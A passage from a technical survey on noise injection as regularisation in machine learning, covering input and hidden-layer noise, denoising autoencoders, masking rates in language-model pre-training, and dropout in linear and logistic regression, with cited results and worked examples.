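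In a finite sample, most inputs have only one target, so there is nothing to average and the term remains η²(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)Δf(xᵢ). The loss then falls if the function curves upwards where its output is below the target, or downwards where its output is above it. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) warned in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective* that this could encourage very high curvature. Nothing in the truncated formula limits how far curvature can lower the loss, which is why Bishop considered it unsuitable for direct use in training. Actual training with noise doesn't have this problem, because the average squared error can't be negative and the higher-order terms eventually offset the reduction.

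An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, described the penalties from input noise as "related to, but distinct from" those of ordinary regularisation. According to *Noise-injected neural networks show promise for use on small-sample expression data*, An objected that the second-derivative term Bishop omits acts as a perturbation. In An's experiments, input noise improved generalisation on both a regression and a classification problem, so the disagreement was about why it works. Adding noise to the targets did not help, because weak target noise only adds a constant to the objective.

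Recent papers often justify dropping the term in another way. Jacobsen and colleagues note that it vanishes if the network fits every training target exactly, and *Noise & pattern* (2025) makes a similar point about a related penalty used to detect anomalies in images. This argument doesn't need unlimited data, but again the term still affects the weights even when its value is zero. The argument also assumes that the network fits the errors in the targets, which the noise is meant to discourage.

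### How close the two are in practice

Rifai and colleagues compared noise with an explicit gradient penalty on images of handwritten digits. These are their test errors for networks with tanh (S-shaped) hidden units:

| Training | MNIST | MNIST in black and white | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 1.82% | 2.01% | 5.74% |
| L2 penalty | 1.66% | 2.20% | 5.6% |
| Input noise | 1.33% | 1.7% | 4.85% |
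| Gradient penalty | 1.31% | 1.65% | 4.85% |
| Gradient penalty and noise | 1.19% | 1.51% | 4.6% |

On MNIST, the test errors for noise and the gradient penalty differed by 2 images out of 10,000. Both did clearly better than the L2 penalty, so input noise isn't equivalent to weight decay outside the linear case. But two methods with similar test errors may have produced different functions, and Rifai and colleagues didn't measure degrees of freedom.

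The best results used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. How small the noise must be for the Taylor expansion to work depends on the network. In *Noise Injection*, Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997) connected Gaussian noise to the heat equation, because averaging a function over the noise smooths it the way diffusion smooths a temperature profile. They showed that the quality of the Taylor approximation depends on how smooth the network is overall, which can't be determined from derivatives at the training points alone.

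Derivatives at the original input cannot fully predict how noise changes the average output of a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, x). Such a network is piecewise linear, so the second-derivative term is zero almost everywhere. But noise can still change the average output by carrying an input across a kink between two linear pieces. Rifai and colleagues found that ReLU networks benefited less from noise than from the explicit penalty.

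### An exact result when only the last layer is trained

Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, do without the small-noise assumption by training only the last layer. The earlier layers, frozen or random, turn each input into features φ(x), and the output is θᵀφ(x). When the targets stay unchanged, the loss averaged over the noise is, apart from a constant, exactly

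(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − θᵀμᵢ)² + θᵀΛθ

where μᵢ is the average of the noisy features for example i, and Λ is their covariance matrix averaged over the examples. This is the earlier split into average output and variance. The penalty is a ridge penalty that weighs most heavily on the directions in which noise moves the features most. It holds for noise of any size, and for other kinds of corruption such as zeroing.

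Noise doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy in the way one would expect from ridge regression. Morisset and colleagues found that when the features couldn't represent the true function, noise could substantially reduce the variance of the fit without always increasing its bias. Their theory doesn't cover networks that learn their features during training.

These formulas all assume that training averages over unlimited fresh noise. In *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, Dhifallah and Lu (2021) studied training on a fixed number ℓ of noisy copies of each of n examples, again with random features. The peak in test error moved from n features to ℓn, the point at which the model could fit all ℓn noisy inputs exactly. As ℓ grew, the effect of the noise approached that of a weighted ridge penalty. Their analysis rests on a conjecture that their simulations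 support.

### Noise in the hidden layers

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended the derivation to networks with noise in the input and every hidden layer. For a loss of half the squared error, the main penalty is

½ Σₖ σₖ²‖Jₖ‖²

where σₖ² is the variance of the noise at layer k, and Jₖ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to that layer's activations. Layer 0 is the input, and its term is the familiar gradient penalty. The slope of a late layer enters more of these terms than the slope of an early one. In a six-layer network, the last layer's slope appears in all six terms and the first layer's in only one, so noise should flatten the later layers most. Camuto and colleagues found this pattern in ReLU networks trained to fit sums of sine waves.

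They also measured the remainder that the formula leaves out, using 1,000 noise draws per estimate. The main penalty was larger than this remainder for every batch they tested at initialisation, with noise variances from 0.1 to 4, and stayed larger through the first 100 training steps. This test is fairly weak, since a remainder smaller than the penalty can still matter and the networks had barely started to learn. Full training runs in which the explicit penalty replaced the noise provide better evidence. On photographs of house numbers, with a noise variance of 0.1, test loss followed a similar course with the penalty as with the noise.

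Noise in the hidden layers can constrain how a network computes a function as well as the function itself. In a network of two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, input noise penalises only the product, through η²‖W₂W₁‖², while hidden noise of variance τ² adds τ²‖W₂‖². If W₁ doubles and W₂ halves, the network computes the same function but the hidden-noise penalty falls to a quarter. Larger hidden activations can therefore remove much of the penalty, unless something else, such as weight decay, limits W₁. They don't reduce the dropout penalty in this way, because dropout noise grows with the activations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses two linear layers with noise on the weights, where the expected error also involves the two matrices separately.

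### Smoothness near the data is not a parameter count

A gradient penalty measures how steep a function is at the training inputs. The function sin(ax), with its single parameter, has an average squared slope of a²/2 over evenly spread inputs, so doubling a quadruples its penalty. A network with a million weights that outputs a constant has zero penalty. Copying every unit in a network's last hidden layer and halving the outgoing weights adds many parameters but leaves the function, and therefore the gradient penalty, unchanged.

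The penalty also applies to input directions in which the data never vary. Images, for example, occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, and Jacobsen and colleagues point out that random noise is therefore almost perpendicular to the surface on which the data lie. Noise confined to the surface penalises only the slope along it. In their experiments, such noise improved generalisation on highly curved surfaces, and on simpler ones it did at least as well as training without noise.

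The gradient penalty limits a network's slope only at the training points. Rifai and colleagues note that a function can be flat at an example and extremely steep right next to it. A network of unlimited flexibility could fit every target exactly and still have zero slope at each training input. Its gradient penalty would then be zero and it would have n degrees of freedom, whatever the value of η².

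Actual noise does limit such a network, because noisy inputs also land between the training points. At any location z, the best output is the average of the training targets, weighted by how likely the noise is to carry each input to z. This is kernel regression, a classical smoothing method that Koistinen and Holmstrom, in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, linked to noisy training. The fitted values are linear in the targets, and the trace of the hat matrix is

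df = Σᵢ 1/Σⱼ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/(2η²))

If no two inputs coincide, the number of degrees of freedom falls steadily from n towards 1 as the noise grows. For 100 inputs spaced one unit apart on a line, it is about 79 at η = 0.5, 40 at η = 1 and 20 at η = 2. The formula depends only on the noise level and the distances between the inputs, not on weights or hidden units. In high dimensions those distances are usually large, and noise much smaller than them would leave the network with nearly n degrees of freedom. An ordinary network is less flexible than the one the formula describes, so its architecture also limits how closely it can follow the targets.

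## Zeroed inputs in a denoising autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder turns the input into hidden values, and a decoder turns these back into a reconstruction. If there are at least as many hidden units as inputs, the network can reach zero error by copying every value, without learning any pattern in the data. The traditional remedy was a bottleneck, with fewer hidden units than inputs. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, instead trained a denoising autoencoder, which receives a corrupted copy of each example and learns to reconstruct the clean version.

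For an example x, one training step has three parts:

1. Zero a fraction q of the values in x, chosen at random, to get x̃.
2. Compute the hidden values h = s(Vx̃ + b) and the reconstruction x̂ = s(Uh + c), where s is a sigmoid.
3. Adjust the weights U and V and the offsets b and c to bring x̂ closer to the clean x.

Vincent and colleagues wanted good initial weights for a classifier. After training one denoising autoencoder, they ran clean examples through its encoder and trained a second on the resulting hidden values, then added a third in the same way. They discarded the decoders, put an output layer on top and trained the whole stack on clean, labelled examples, so corruption affects the classifier only through its initial weights.

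### Why corruption discourages copying

A network that copies x̃ gets the zeroed values wrong. To restore a zeroed pixel, a network has to use other pixels that tend to vary with it, so it has to learn how the inputs are related. But the surviving values are also part of the target, and copying is often the best way to reproduce them, so Vincent and colleagues' conclusion that a denoising autoencoder cannot learn to copy its input is too strong. In a linear autoencoder, one can calculate how much copying remains.

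### The linear solution

Take inputs with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and let D be the diagonal matrix of their variances. Corruption zeroes each value with probability q and divides the survivors by 1 − q, so the average of x̃ is still x. Without sigmoids, and with a wide enough hidden layer, the encoder and decoder amount to a single matrix W that can take any values. Averaging over the data and the noise gives

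E[x̃x̃ᵀ] = Σ + (q/(1 − q))D and E[xx̃ᵀ] = Σ

The extra term appears only on the diagonal because the noise in one input is independent of the noise in another. The W that minimises the average of ‖x − Wx̃‖² satisfies W E[x̃x̃ᵀ] = E[xx̃ᵀ], so

W = Σ(Σ + (q/(1 − q))D)⁻¹

Steck (2020) derived this solution in *Autoencoders that don't overfit towards the Identity* and showed that zeroing inputs affects a linear autoencoder only by adding a ridge penalty. The penalty on the weights leaving an input is proportional to that input's variance. Unlike in ordinary ridge regression, changing an input's units therefore doesn't change how strongly the penalty shrinks its weights.

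For two inputs with variance 1 and q = 0.5, the factor q/(1 − q) is 1, and W multiplies the component along a direction with variance s² by s²/(s² + 1). If the inputs are uncorrelated, every direction has variance 1, so W halves every component. If their correlation is 0.9, the direction in which they rise together has variance 1.9, and the direction in which they differ has variance 0.1.

| Corruption rate q | Uncorrelated: kept in each direction | Trace of W | Correlation 0.9: kept when inputs move together | Kept when they differ | Trace of W |
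|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

With correlated inputs and q = 0.5, the reconstruction of the first input is 0.37x₁ + 0.28x₂. The network uses the second input but still gives more weight to the first, so corruption has reduced the copying without removing it.

Vincent and colleagues did not rescale the surviving values, which in the linear case makes the best W larger by a factor of 1/(1 − q) than it would be with rescaling. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the best W is then exactly the identity matrix for any q below 1. The network can do no better than copy the surviving values, because it cannot recover the missing ones from them. In their 2010 paper, Vincent and colleagues noted that filling in missing values depends on relationships between inputs and probably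 makes less sense when there are very few inputs.

### Why the trace is not a count of degrees of freedom

The trace of W resembles the ridge formula for degrees of freedom. It sums how much each reconstructed value changes when its own input changes, and it falls steadily as q rises. But Efron's definition holds the inputs fixed while the targets vary, and in an autoencoder the targets are the inputs. The trace also treats W as fixed, although changing a training example would change the learned W. With unlimited data, W would depend only on Σ and q, and training and test error would be equal, but the trace in the correlated example would still be 0.75.

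The trace can even be zero for a useful network. In 2010 Vincent and colleagues tried giving more weight to errors on the corrupted values. In the extreme version, called full emphasis, only those errors count. Steck proved that full emphasis removes the diagonal of W from the training objective. With the diagonal set to zero, the best reconstruction in the correlated example is 0.45x₂ for the first input and 0.45x₁ for the second. The trace is zero and the network no longer copies its inputs, but each output still depends on the other input.

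*Enabling hyperparameter optimization in sequential autoencoders for spiking neural data* (2019) tests a similar method on data whose noise-free signal was known. An unconstrained linear autoencoder learned the identity function and reproduced the noise along with the signal. When only the errors on dropped values were counted, the autoencoder fit the observed data much worse but estimated the true signal much better, so in this case the gain did come from less overfitting.

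### Corruption and weight decay in linear autoencoders

Steck compared the methods on recommendation data, where a model sees some of the items a person has chosen and ranks others. The test items are never among the inputs, so copying doesn't help. On a standard ranking score from 0 to 1, these were the results for linear autoencoders of rank 1,000:

| Training | Netflix | Million Song Data |
|---|---|---|
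| Weight decay on encoder and decoder | 0.357 | 0.249 |
| Zeroed inputs | 0.383 | 0.309 |
| Zeroed inputs, full emphasis | 0.394 | 0.320 |

Weight decay differs from zeroing in two ways. It penalises the encoder and decoder separately instead of their product, and it applies the same multiplier to every item. Penalising the product raised the Million Song score from 0.249 to 0.266. Also scaling the penalty by each item's variance raised it to 0.314, so most of the gain came from the scaling.

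*Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders* (Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper, 2018) analysed additive noise instead of zeroing. As in linear regression with noisy inputs, the trained network keeps a fraction d/(d + nη²) of a direction with eigenvalue d. Weight decay can produce the same fraction in any one direction, but the multiplier needed depends on d, so a single setting cannot match the effect of noise in every direction. Weight decay also delayed learning when the learning rates were equal, while noise did not.

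Pretorius and colleagues' predictions agreed well with the training of linear autoencoders on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. ReLU autoencoders behaved similarly, though the researchers ran each experiment only once. They measured how much of each direction the network kept and did not study generalisation.

### The rates Vincent and colleagues tried

For most image tasks in the 2010 paper, Vincent and colleagues tried corruption rates of 0, 10, 25 and 40% and chose between them on validation data. These are test errors for classifiers with three hidden layers:

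| Task | No corruption | With corruption | Chosen rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3.46% | 2.84% | 10% |
| Rotated digits | 10.30% | 9.53% | 25% |
| Digits on random pixels | 11.28% | 10.30% | 40% |
| Digits on photographs | 23.00% | 16.68% | 25% |
| Rotated digits on photographs | 51.93% | 43.76% | 25% |
| Convex or non-convex shapes | 18.41% | 19.06% | 10% |

The increase for convex shapes was within the margin of error. In a finer search on rotated digits with photographic backgrounds, a wide range of corruption rates worked better than using none, so the chosen rates are not precise optima.

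Although all five digit tasks had 10,000 training images, the chosen corruption rate ranged from 10% to 40%. This is consistent with the best rate depending on the structure of the images as well as the amount of data, but a network may also overfit some of the tasks more easily than others.

Two other experiments are more informative. Vincent and colleagues trained autoencoders on small patches of natural images and examined what each hidden unit responded to. The units became edge detectors when trained with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, but not when trained with weight decay at any of ten strengths from 0.0001 to 1. In the other experiment, ordinary autoencoders received images with some pixels set to zero and learned to reproduce those damaged images. This sometimes increased the classifier's error and sometimes reduced it slightly, but was clearly less useful than reconstructing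 the clean image. Adding noise was evidently not enough unless the network also learned to remove it.

Vincent and colleagues also gave a reason for high corruption rates that is unrelated to overfitting. Suppose every input has an exact duplicate. A network can then restore a missing value by copying the duplicate, without learning anything else about the data. If inputs are zeroed independently, the duplicate survives 90% of the time at q = 0.1 and 25% of the time at q = 0.75. The more redundant the inputs are, the more of them have to be removed before the network must learn other relationships.

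### Masking rates in language models

Masked language models apply the same idea to text. During pre-training, a special symbol replaces some of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage, and the model predicts the originals. The loss normally counts only the masked tokens, as in full emphasis. BERT masked 15% of tokens, and most of its successors kept that rate.

Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, found that the best average masking rate rose with model size, from 15% at 51 million parameters to 20% at 124 million and 40% at 354 million. Even at 80%, the largest model kept 95% of its performance after fine-tuning, although it could hardly reconstruct the text.

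If masking worked mainly by preventing overfitting, this pattern would make sense, because larger models usually have more room to overfit. But changing the masking rate does two things at once. It hides more of the context, and it gives the model more tokens to predict. Wettig and colleagues separated these effects. To hide 5% of the tokens but predict 40%, for example, they made eight copies of each passage and hid a different 5% in each. They then measured accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another:

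| Tokens hidden | Tokens predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 83.7% |
| 20% | 20% | 84.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 84.5% |
| 20% | 40% | 85.7% |
| 10% | 40% | 86.3% |
| 5% | 40% | 86.9% |

With the number of predictions fixed, hiding less text always improved accuracy. The advantage of 40% masking over 20% therefore came from the extra predictions, while the corruption itself reduced accuracy. But the runs with little corruption required up to eight times as much computation, which may explain some of their higher accuracy.

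More recent work with much longer training has reversed the finding about model size. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) trained models with 150 million, 380 million and 1.3 billion parameters on one to five trillion tokens. They used more text at lower masking rates because models learn more slowly at those rates. At all three sizes, performance on classification and question answering fell as the masking rate rose. Park and colleagues attribute the earlier preference for high rates to short training runs, in which faster learning matters more. There was already some evidence for this in the 2022 results. When Wettig and colleagues trained for over four times as many steps, 40% masking did only about as well as 15%.

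The best rate also depends on what the model is for. Park and colleagues found that 50% masking was best for retrieval (finding documents relevant to a query). *Avey-B* (2026) reports the same for retrieval but a best rate of 20–30% for most other tasks. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025), a 210-million-parameter model averaged 51.7 on question answering at 20% masking and 48.7 at 50%.

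### Overfitting or an informative task

*Learning invariant features through local space contraction* (2011) reflects the older view that corruption is a form of regularisation, stating that the degree of one controls the degree of the other. The formula for W supports this for linear autoencoders. In masked pre-training, the best masking rate seems to have little to do with overfitting. Park and colleagues trained two models on 8.8 trillion tokens at 30% masking, and the loss on both the training text and separate validation text was still falling at the end, although performance on the tasks they cared about had levelled off after one to two trillion tokens. If the models had been overfitting the text, the validation loss should have risen. Park and colleagues did not run this test at other masking rates, but overfitting also cannot easily explain why classification and retrieval work best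 at opposite rates when both use the same pre-trained models.

Results from other kinds of data also suggest that the rate mainly determines what the network learns from the task. For satellite images, *WaveMAE* (2025) found that 75% masking worked better overall than 60% or 90%, and attributes the weaker results at lower rates to the task being too easy. For recordings of brain activity, *CodeBrain* (2025) found that rates of 40–60% worked best. Masking only 10% gave a lower training loss but worse performance on later tasks. Neighbouring patches of an image are often nearly interchangeable, like the identical twins in Vincent and colleagues' argument, while a missing word is usually harder to infer from the words next to it.

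Park and colleagues found that the effective rank of the learned representation, roughly the number of dimensions the model uses to represent passages, tended to rise with the masking rate, so more masking does not simplify the representation by every measure either. In the linear example with correlated inputs, higher corruption instead lowers the effective rank, because it suppresses the weak direction proportionally more than the strong one. Park and colleagues could not tell whether the higher rank caused the better retrieval. When they used a separate penalty to raise the rank at 6% masking, retrieval improved less than it did with 50% masking, and classification got worse.

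## Dropout in linear and logistic regression

Dropout on the inputs of a linear model zeroes features at random, as corruption does in a linear autoencoder. But a regression model predicts a target separate from its inputs, so Efron's definition of degrees of freedom applies again. In linear regression, the dropout rate and the correlations between features determine the degrees of freedom exactly. Logistic regression is harder to analyze, and the usual approximation fails when predictions are confident.

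### The induced penalty

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derived the penalty for generalised linear models, a family that includes both kinds of regression. Each model computes a score s = x·β, and its loss, apart from a constant, is

A(s) − ys

where A(s) is s²/2 for linear regression and ln(1 + eˢ) for logistic regression. With the usual rescaling, dropout replaces x with an x̃ whose average is x. The term ys therefore keeps its value on average, and dropout adds only

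R(β) = Σᵢ (E[A(x̃ᵢ·β)] − A(xᵢ·β))

R is never negative, because A is convex and so its average over the noise is at least its value at the average score. The labels do not appear in R, and Wager and colleagues point out that this justifies the common practice of predicting from intact features after training, since averaging the loss over noisy features would select the same answer.

The same Taylor expansion as for Gaussian noise reduces R to half of A″(s) times the variance of the noisy score, summed over the examples. Feature j contributes δ/(1 − δ) · xᵢⱼ²βⱼ² to that variance, so

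R(β) ≈ ½ · δ/(1 − δ) · Σᵢ Σⱼ A″(xᵢ·β) xᵢⱼ²βⱼ²

Here A″ is the variance of the target according to the model, which is 1 in linear regression and f(1 − f) in logistic regression, where f is the predicted probability. (The paper's formula for the variance of the noisy score has a stray ½, but its formula for the penalty is right.)

### Degrees of freedom in linear regression

For linear regression the approximation is exact, because A has no derivatives beyond the second. Doubling the loss to match the earlier ridge notation gives

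‖y − Xβ‖² + (δ/(1 − δ)) Σⱼ ‖Xⱼ‖²βⱼ²

where Xⱼ is the column of values for feature j. This is ridge regression after standardising the features, with λ = nδ/(1 − δ) if each column's squares sum to n.

Suppose the p features are orthogonal. Each one then contributes

‖Xⱼ‖²/(‖Xⱼ‖² + (δ/(1 − δ))‖Xⱼ‖²) = 1 − δ

and the model has exactly (1 − δ)p degrees of freedom. This is also the average number of features present at a training step, so the rule of thumb that Srivastava and colleagues gave for layers of units is literally true here. With 10 features, 100 observations and noise of variance 1, a dropout rate of 0.5 cuts the optimism from 0.2 to 0.1.

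Correlated features need the eigenvalues κⱼ of XᵀX/n, computed on standardised features. They add up to p, and

df = Σⱼ κⱼ/(κⱼ + δ/(1 − δ))

| Features | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| The same feature twice | 1 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| The same feature ten times | 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| Two uncorrelated features | 2 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
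| Two features with correlation 0.9 | 2 | 1.42 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

Entering a feature twice adds no information, but at δ = 0.5 it raises the degrees of freedom from 1/2 to 2/3, because the two copies can share the coefficient and dropout removes both at once only a quarter of the time. Redundancy therefore weakens the penalty on whatever the features have in common. It also strengthens the penalty on their differences, and this second effect is larger in total, so p features have at most (1 − δ)p degrees of freedom, whatever their correlations.

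The degrees of freedom can only fall as δ rises. As with Gaussian input noise, the shrinkage does not fade as data accumulate, so the bias it causes remains. But the shrinkage also limits the weak directions that cause the peak in double descent. Yang and Suzuki (2023), in *Dropout Drops Double Descent*, proved that for a fixed rate within a certain range, expected test error in linear regression falls as the sample grows. They believe this also holds when the best rate is chosen for each sample size, but they support that claim with experiments rather than a proof.

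### Rare features in logistic regression

The approximate penalty for logistic regression is

½ · δ/(1 − δ) · Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ(1 − fᵢ) xᵢⱼ²βⱼ²

An L2 penalty depends only on βⱼ. With the dropout penalty in logistic regression, a large coefficient adds to the penalty only in examples where its feature is non-zero, and it adds little when the prediction is confident. A word that appears in few documents but determines the class whenever it appears can therefore have a large coefficient with only a small penalty.

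A rare feature gets a lower dropout penalty only if the model is also confident when the feature is active. A feature that is active in 4% of examples, with a mean square of 25 when active, has the same sum of squares as a feature that is always active with a mean square of 1, so in linear regression the two would have the same penalty. In logistic regression, if the score is 2 whenever the rare feature is active, f(1 − f) is about 0.105 in those examples instead of the maximum of 0.25, which lowers the penalty.

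Wager and colleagues built a simulation around this case. It had 50 useful features in five groups of ten, and 1,000 nuisance features that were always active. Each example activated one group with probability 20%, and all ten features in the group then had the same sign. A training set had 75 examples, so each useful feature was active in only three of them. With near-optimal settings (δ = 0.9 for dropout and λ = 32 for L2), the average accuracies over 100 runs were:

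| Test examples | L2 penalty | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Some useful features active | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| All | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The difference in the second row is small because 80% of the examples contain no usable signal, and no method can beat 50% on those. The simulation confirms the mechanism in a setting designed to bring it out. The effect also depends on the useful features appearing in groups. Wager and colleagues note that dropout favours a rare feature only if the features active alongside it help the model reach a confident prediction.

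The gains were smaller on real text. On each of six document-classification data sets, logistic regression was more accurate with the approximate dropout penalty than with an L2 penalty, by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. Because the penalty does not depend on the labels, Wager and colleagues could also estimate it from unlabelled documents. Doing so improved accuracy on five of the data sets but reduced it on the sixth, from 81.2% to 80.3%.

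### The exact logistic penalty

Wager and colleagues found the approximation accurate for most of a training run on newsgroup posts, with some deterioration once predictions became very confident. Helmbold and Long (2014), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, studied the exact penalty and found that it behaves quite differently there. These are the two penalties for one example with one active feature at δ = 0.5:

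| Score | Exact penalty | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.097 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.229 | 0.210 |
| 5 | 0.340 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.002 |

As the prediction becomes more confident, the exact dropout penalty levels off at δ ln 2, whereas the approximation falls towards zero and an L2 penalty keeps growing. The limit is δ ln 2 because, however large the coefficient, dropout removes the feature with probability δ, and the model then predicts a probability of 1/2, which gives a loss of ln 2.

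A simpler form of the argument about rare features still holds. Helmbold and Long proved that when only one coefficient is non-zero, its average penalty is at most δ ln 2 times the share of examples in which its feature is active. For a feature active in 4% of examples, the bound is 0.014 at δ = 0.5, whatever the feature's scale. The bound grows linearly with δ, whereas the approximation goes to infinity as δ approaches 1.

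With two active features, the signs of the weights matter more than their size. For an example in which both features equal 1, again at δ = 0.5:

| Weights | Score | Sum of squared weights | Exact dropout penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 5 | 25 | 0.34 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.17 |
| 5 and −5 | 0 | 50 | 2.15 |

Raising the second weight from 0 to 5, to match the first, doubles the L2 penalty. It also halves the dropout penalty, because the model can now use either feature when the other is dropped. Equal and opposite weights cancel only when both features are kept, so their dropout penalty grows without limit as the weights grow. Setting every weight to zero gives a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, so the average dropout penalty of the trained weights never exceeds that.

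Each regulariser can therefore fail on data that suit the other. In one of Helmbold and Long's constructions, every label is 1 and there is an even number p of features, each equal to 1 or −1. The first feature is right 90% of the time. Exactly p/2 of the others are right in each example, so a majority vote among them is always correct. A weak enough L2 penalty leads to perfect predictions. Dropout at δ = 0.5 has an error rate of at least 10% when p exceeds 125, because the other features conflict in every example and the model relies on the first feature instead. In another construction, classifying every example correctly takes a very large weight on one nearly perfect feature. Dropout with any rate up to 0.5 makes no errors in this case, while an L2 penalty over a wide range of strengths leads to errors on at least a seventh of examples. Both results assume unlimited data, so they concern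 bias, not overfitting.

### Dropout can raise the degrees of freedom

*Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks* (Gao and Jojic, 2016) applies the sensitivity definition of degrees of freedom to classifiers' fitted probabilities. Dropout in logistic regression again gives about (1 − δ)p degrees of freedom if all predicted probabilities are near one half and the features are orthogonal. This approximation can fail when predictions are confident, even in the smallest model.

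Take a single feature that equals 1 in every example, so that the model predicts the same probability for all of them. If a share ȳ of the labels are 1, the minimum of the averaged loss is at

β = (1 − δ) ln(ȳ/(1 − ȳ))

At δ = 0.5 and ȳ = 0.9, the model predicts 0.75. A small change in ȳ changes that prediction by 1.04 times as much, so the model has 1.04 degrees of freedom, compared with 1 without dropout. At ȳ = 0.99 it has about 4.2. The increase occurs because dropout pulls the score back to a steeper part of the sigmoid, where the same change in score changes the probability more. An L2 penalty cannot raise the degrees of freedom above 1 here because it is convex, whereas the dropout penalty flattens out.

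The answer also depends on how one measures error. In this example, dropout halves the score, which exactly halves the expected gap in log-loss between training labels and fresh labels but increases the gap in squared error. Gao and Jojic start from the log-loss gap but replace the unknown true probabilities with fitted ones, which is inaccurate when dropout has moved the fitted probabilities a long way.

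### Short documents and small samples

The penalty may not be the only source of the advantage on text. In *Altitude Training*, Wager, Fithian and colleagues (2014) analysed dropout that deletes each word of a document with probability δ. In their model, a document's word counts are independent Poisson variables given its topic. A classifier's score for a long document is then roughly Gaussian. Deleting words multiplies the ratio of the score's mean to its standard deviation by √(1 − δ), so the shortened documents used in training are harder to classify than the whole documents used at test time. For example, if the ratio is 2.5 for whole documents, a classifier gets 3.9% of half-length documents wrong but only 0.6% of whole ones.

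For a vocabulary of p words and n training documents, a standard bound on the excess error is of order √(p/n). Dropout at δ = 0.5 improves this to p/n, plus a term that shrinks as documents get longer. The proof requires the useful information to be spread over many words. It bounds the error relative to the best linear classifier for shortened documents, which may not be the best for whole documents.

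That bias matters more as the training set grows. Dropout rates between 0 and 1 give classifiers ranging from ordinary logistic regression to something close to naive Bayes, which treats words as independent within each class. In a simulation with 1,000-word documents, a dropout rate of δ = 0.95 was nearly optimal for moderate training sets, but lower rates were better for large ones. On a set of 1,200 film reviews with 50,922 word features, accuracy likewise improved faster at first with higher rates and then levelled off.

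### What training with random masks converges to

All these formulas describe the minimum of a loss averaged over every possible mask, whereas training draws one mask at a time. In *Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model*, Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024) analysed gradient descent for linear regression with a fixed learning rate and a new mask at each step. The expected weights approach the minimum of the averaged loss exponentially fast, but the weights in any single run keep moving around it. When features are correlated, removing one changes the best coefficients for the others, so each mask pulls the weights toward slightly different values. The extra variance this causes disappears when the features are orthogonal. If XᵀX is invertible and every feature is correlated with at least one other, the variance stays above a positive bound that grows with the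 learning rate.

The extra variance from the random masks does not change the degrees of freedom. The masks are independent of the targets, so only the fit averaged over masks contributes to the covariance between targets and fitted values, and this average fit converges to the ridge solution. The variance raises the error on training targets and fresh targets by the same amount. Averaging the weights over training removes it, but more slowly than the expected weights converge.

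Li, Schmidt-Hieber and Wu (2024) showed in *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* that with a small enough learning rate, the weights settle into a single long-run distribution, whatever their starting values. This holds even with more features than observations, where gradient descent without dropout would keep part of its starting weights. Li and colleagues also extended the theory to stochastic gradient descent, which uses newly sampled data at each step.

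Two details of the procedure decide whether there is any shrinkage at all:

- **Rescaling.** As in a linear autoencoder with uncorrelated inputs, unscaled masks cause no shrinkage when the features are orthogonal. The averaged loss then has its minimum at ordinary least squares, with p degrees of freedom. Clara and colleagues note that rescaling can make the estimates worse, because with enough data the unscaled coefficients converge to the true ones and the scaled ones do not.
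- **Where the mask acts.** Clara and colleagues also studied a simplified version that computes the gradient of the full model and then updates a random subset of the weights. If XᵀX is invertible and the learning rate is small enough, this converges to ordinary least squares. Random updates alone therefore don't regularise the model. The mask has to change its predictions.

### Dropout rates that adapt to the weights

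Some methods give each weight its own dropout rate and lower the rate as the weight grows. LeJeune, Javadi and Baraniuk (2021), in *The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin*, showed that in linear regression with standardised features this amounts to a penalty that grows more slowly than the square of the weight. Such penalties push small weights towards zero and shrink large ones relatively little, so they tend to produce sparse models.

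The lasso is the simplest case. At a fixed rate, dropout pulls a weight w towards zero with a force proportional to wδ/(1 − δ). Now let the rate be

δ = λ/(λ + |w|)

The pull toward zero becomes λ in size for every non-zero weight, the same as under a lasso penalty. With λ = 1, dropout removes a weight of 0.1 about 91% of the time, a weight of 1 half the time and a weight of 9 only 10% of the time.

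Other dropout rules correspond to other penalties. LeJeune and colleagues computed the penalty for variational dropout, which learns a noise level for each weight, and found that it closely resembles a logarithmic penalty used in sparse regression. The equivalence between dropout and a penalty is exact only for linear regression, but in deep networks they found that variational dropout performed similarly to methods that applied its penalty directly.

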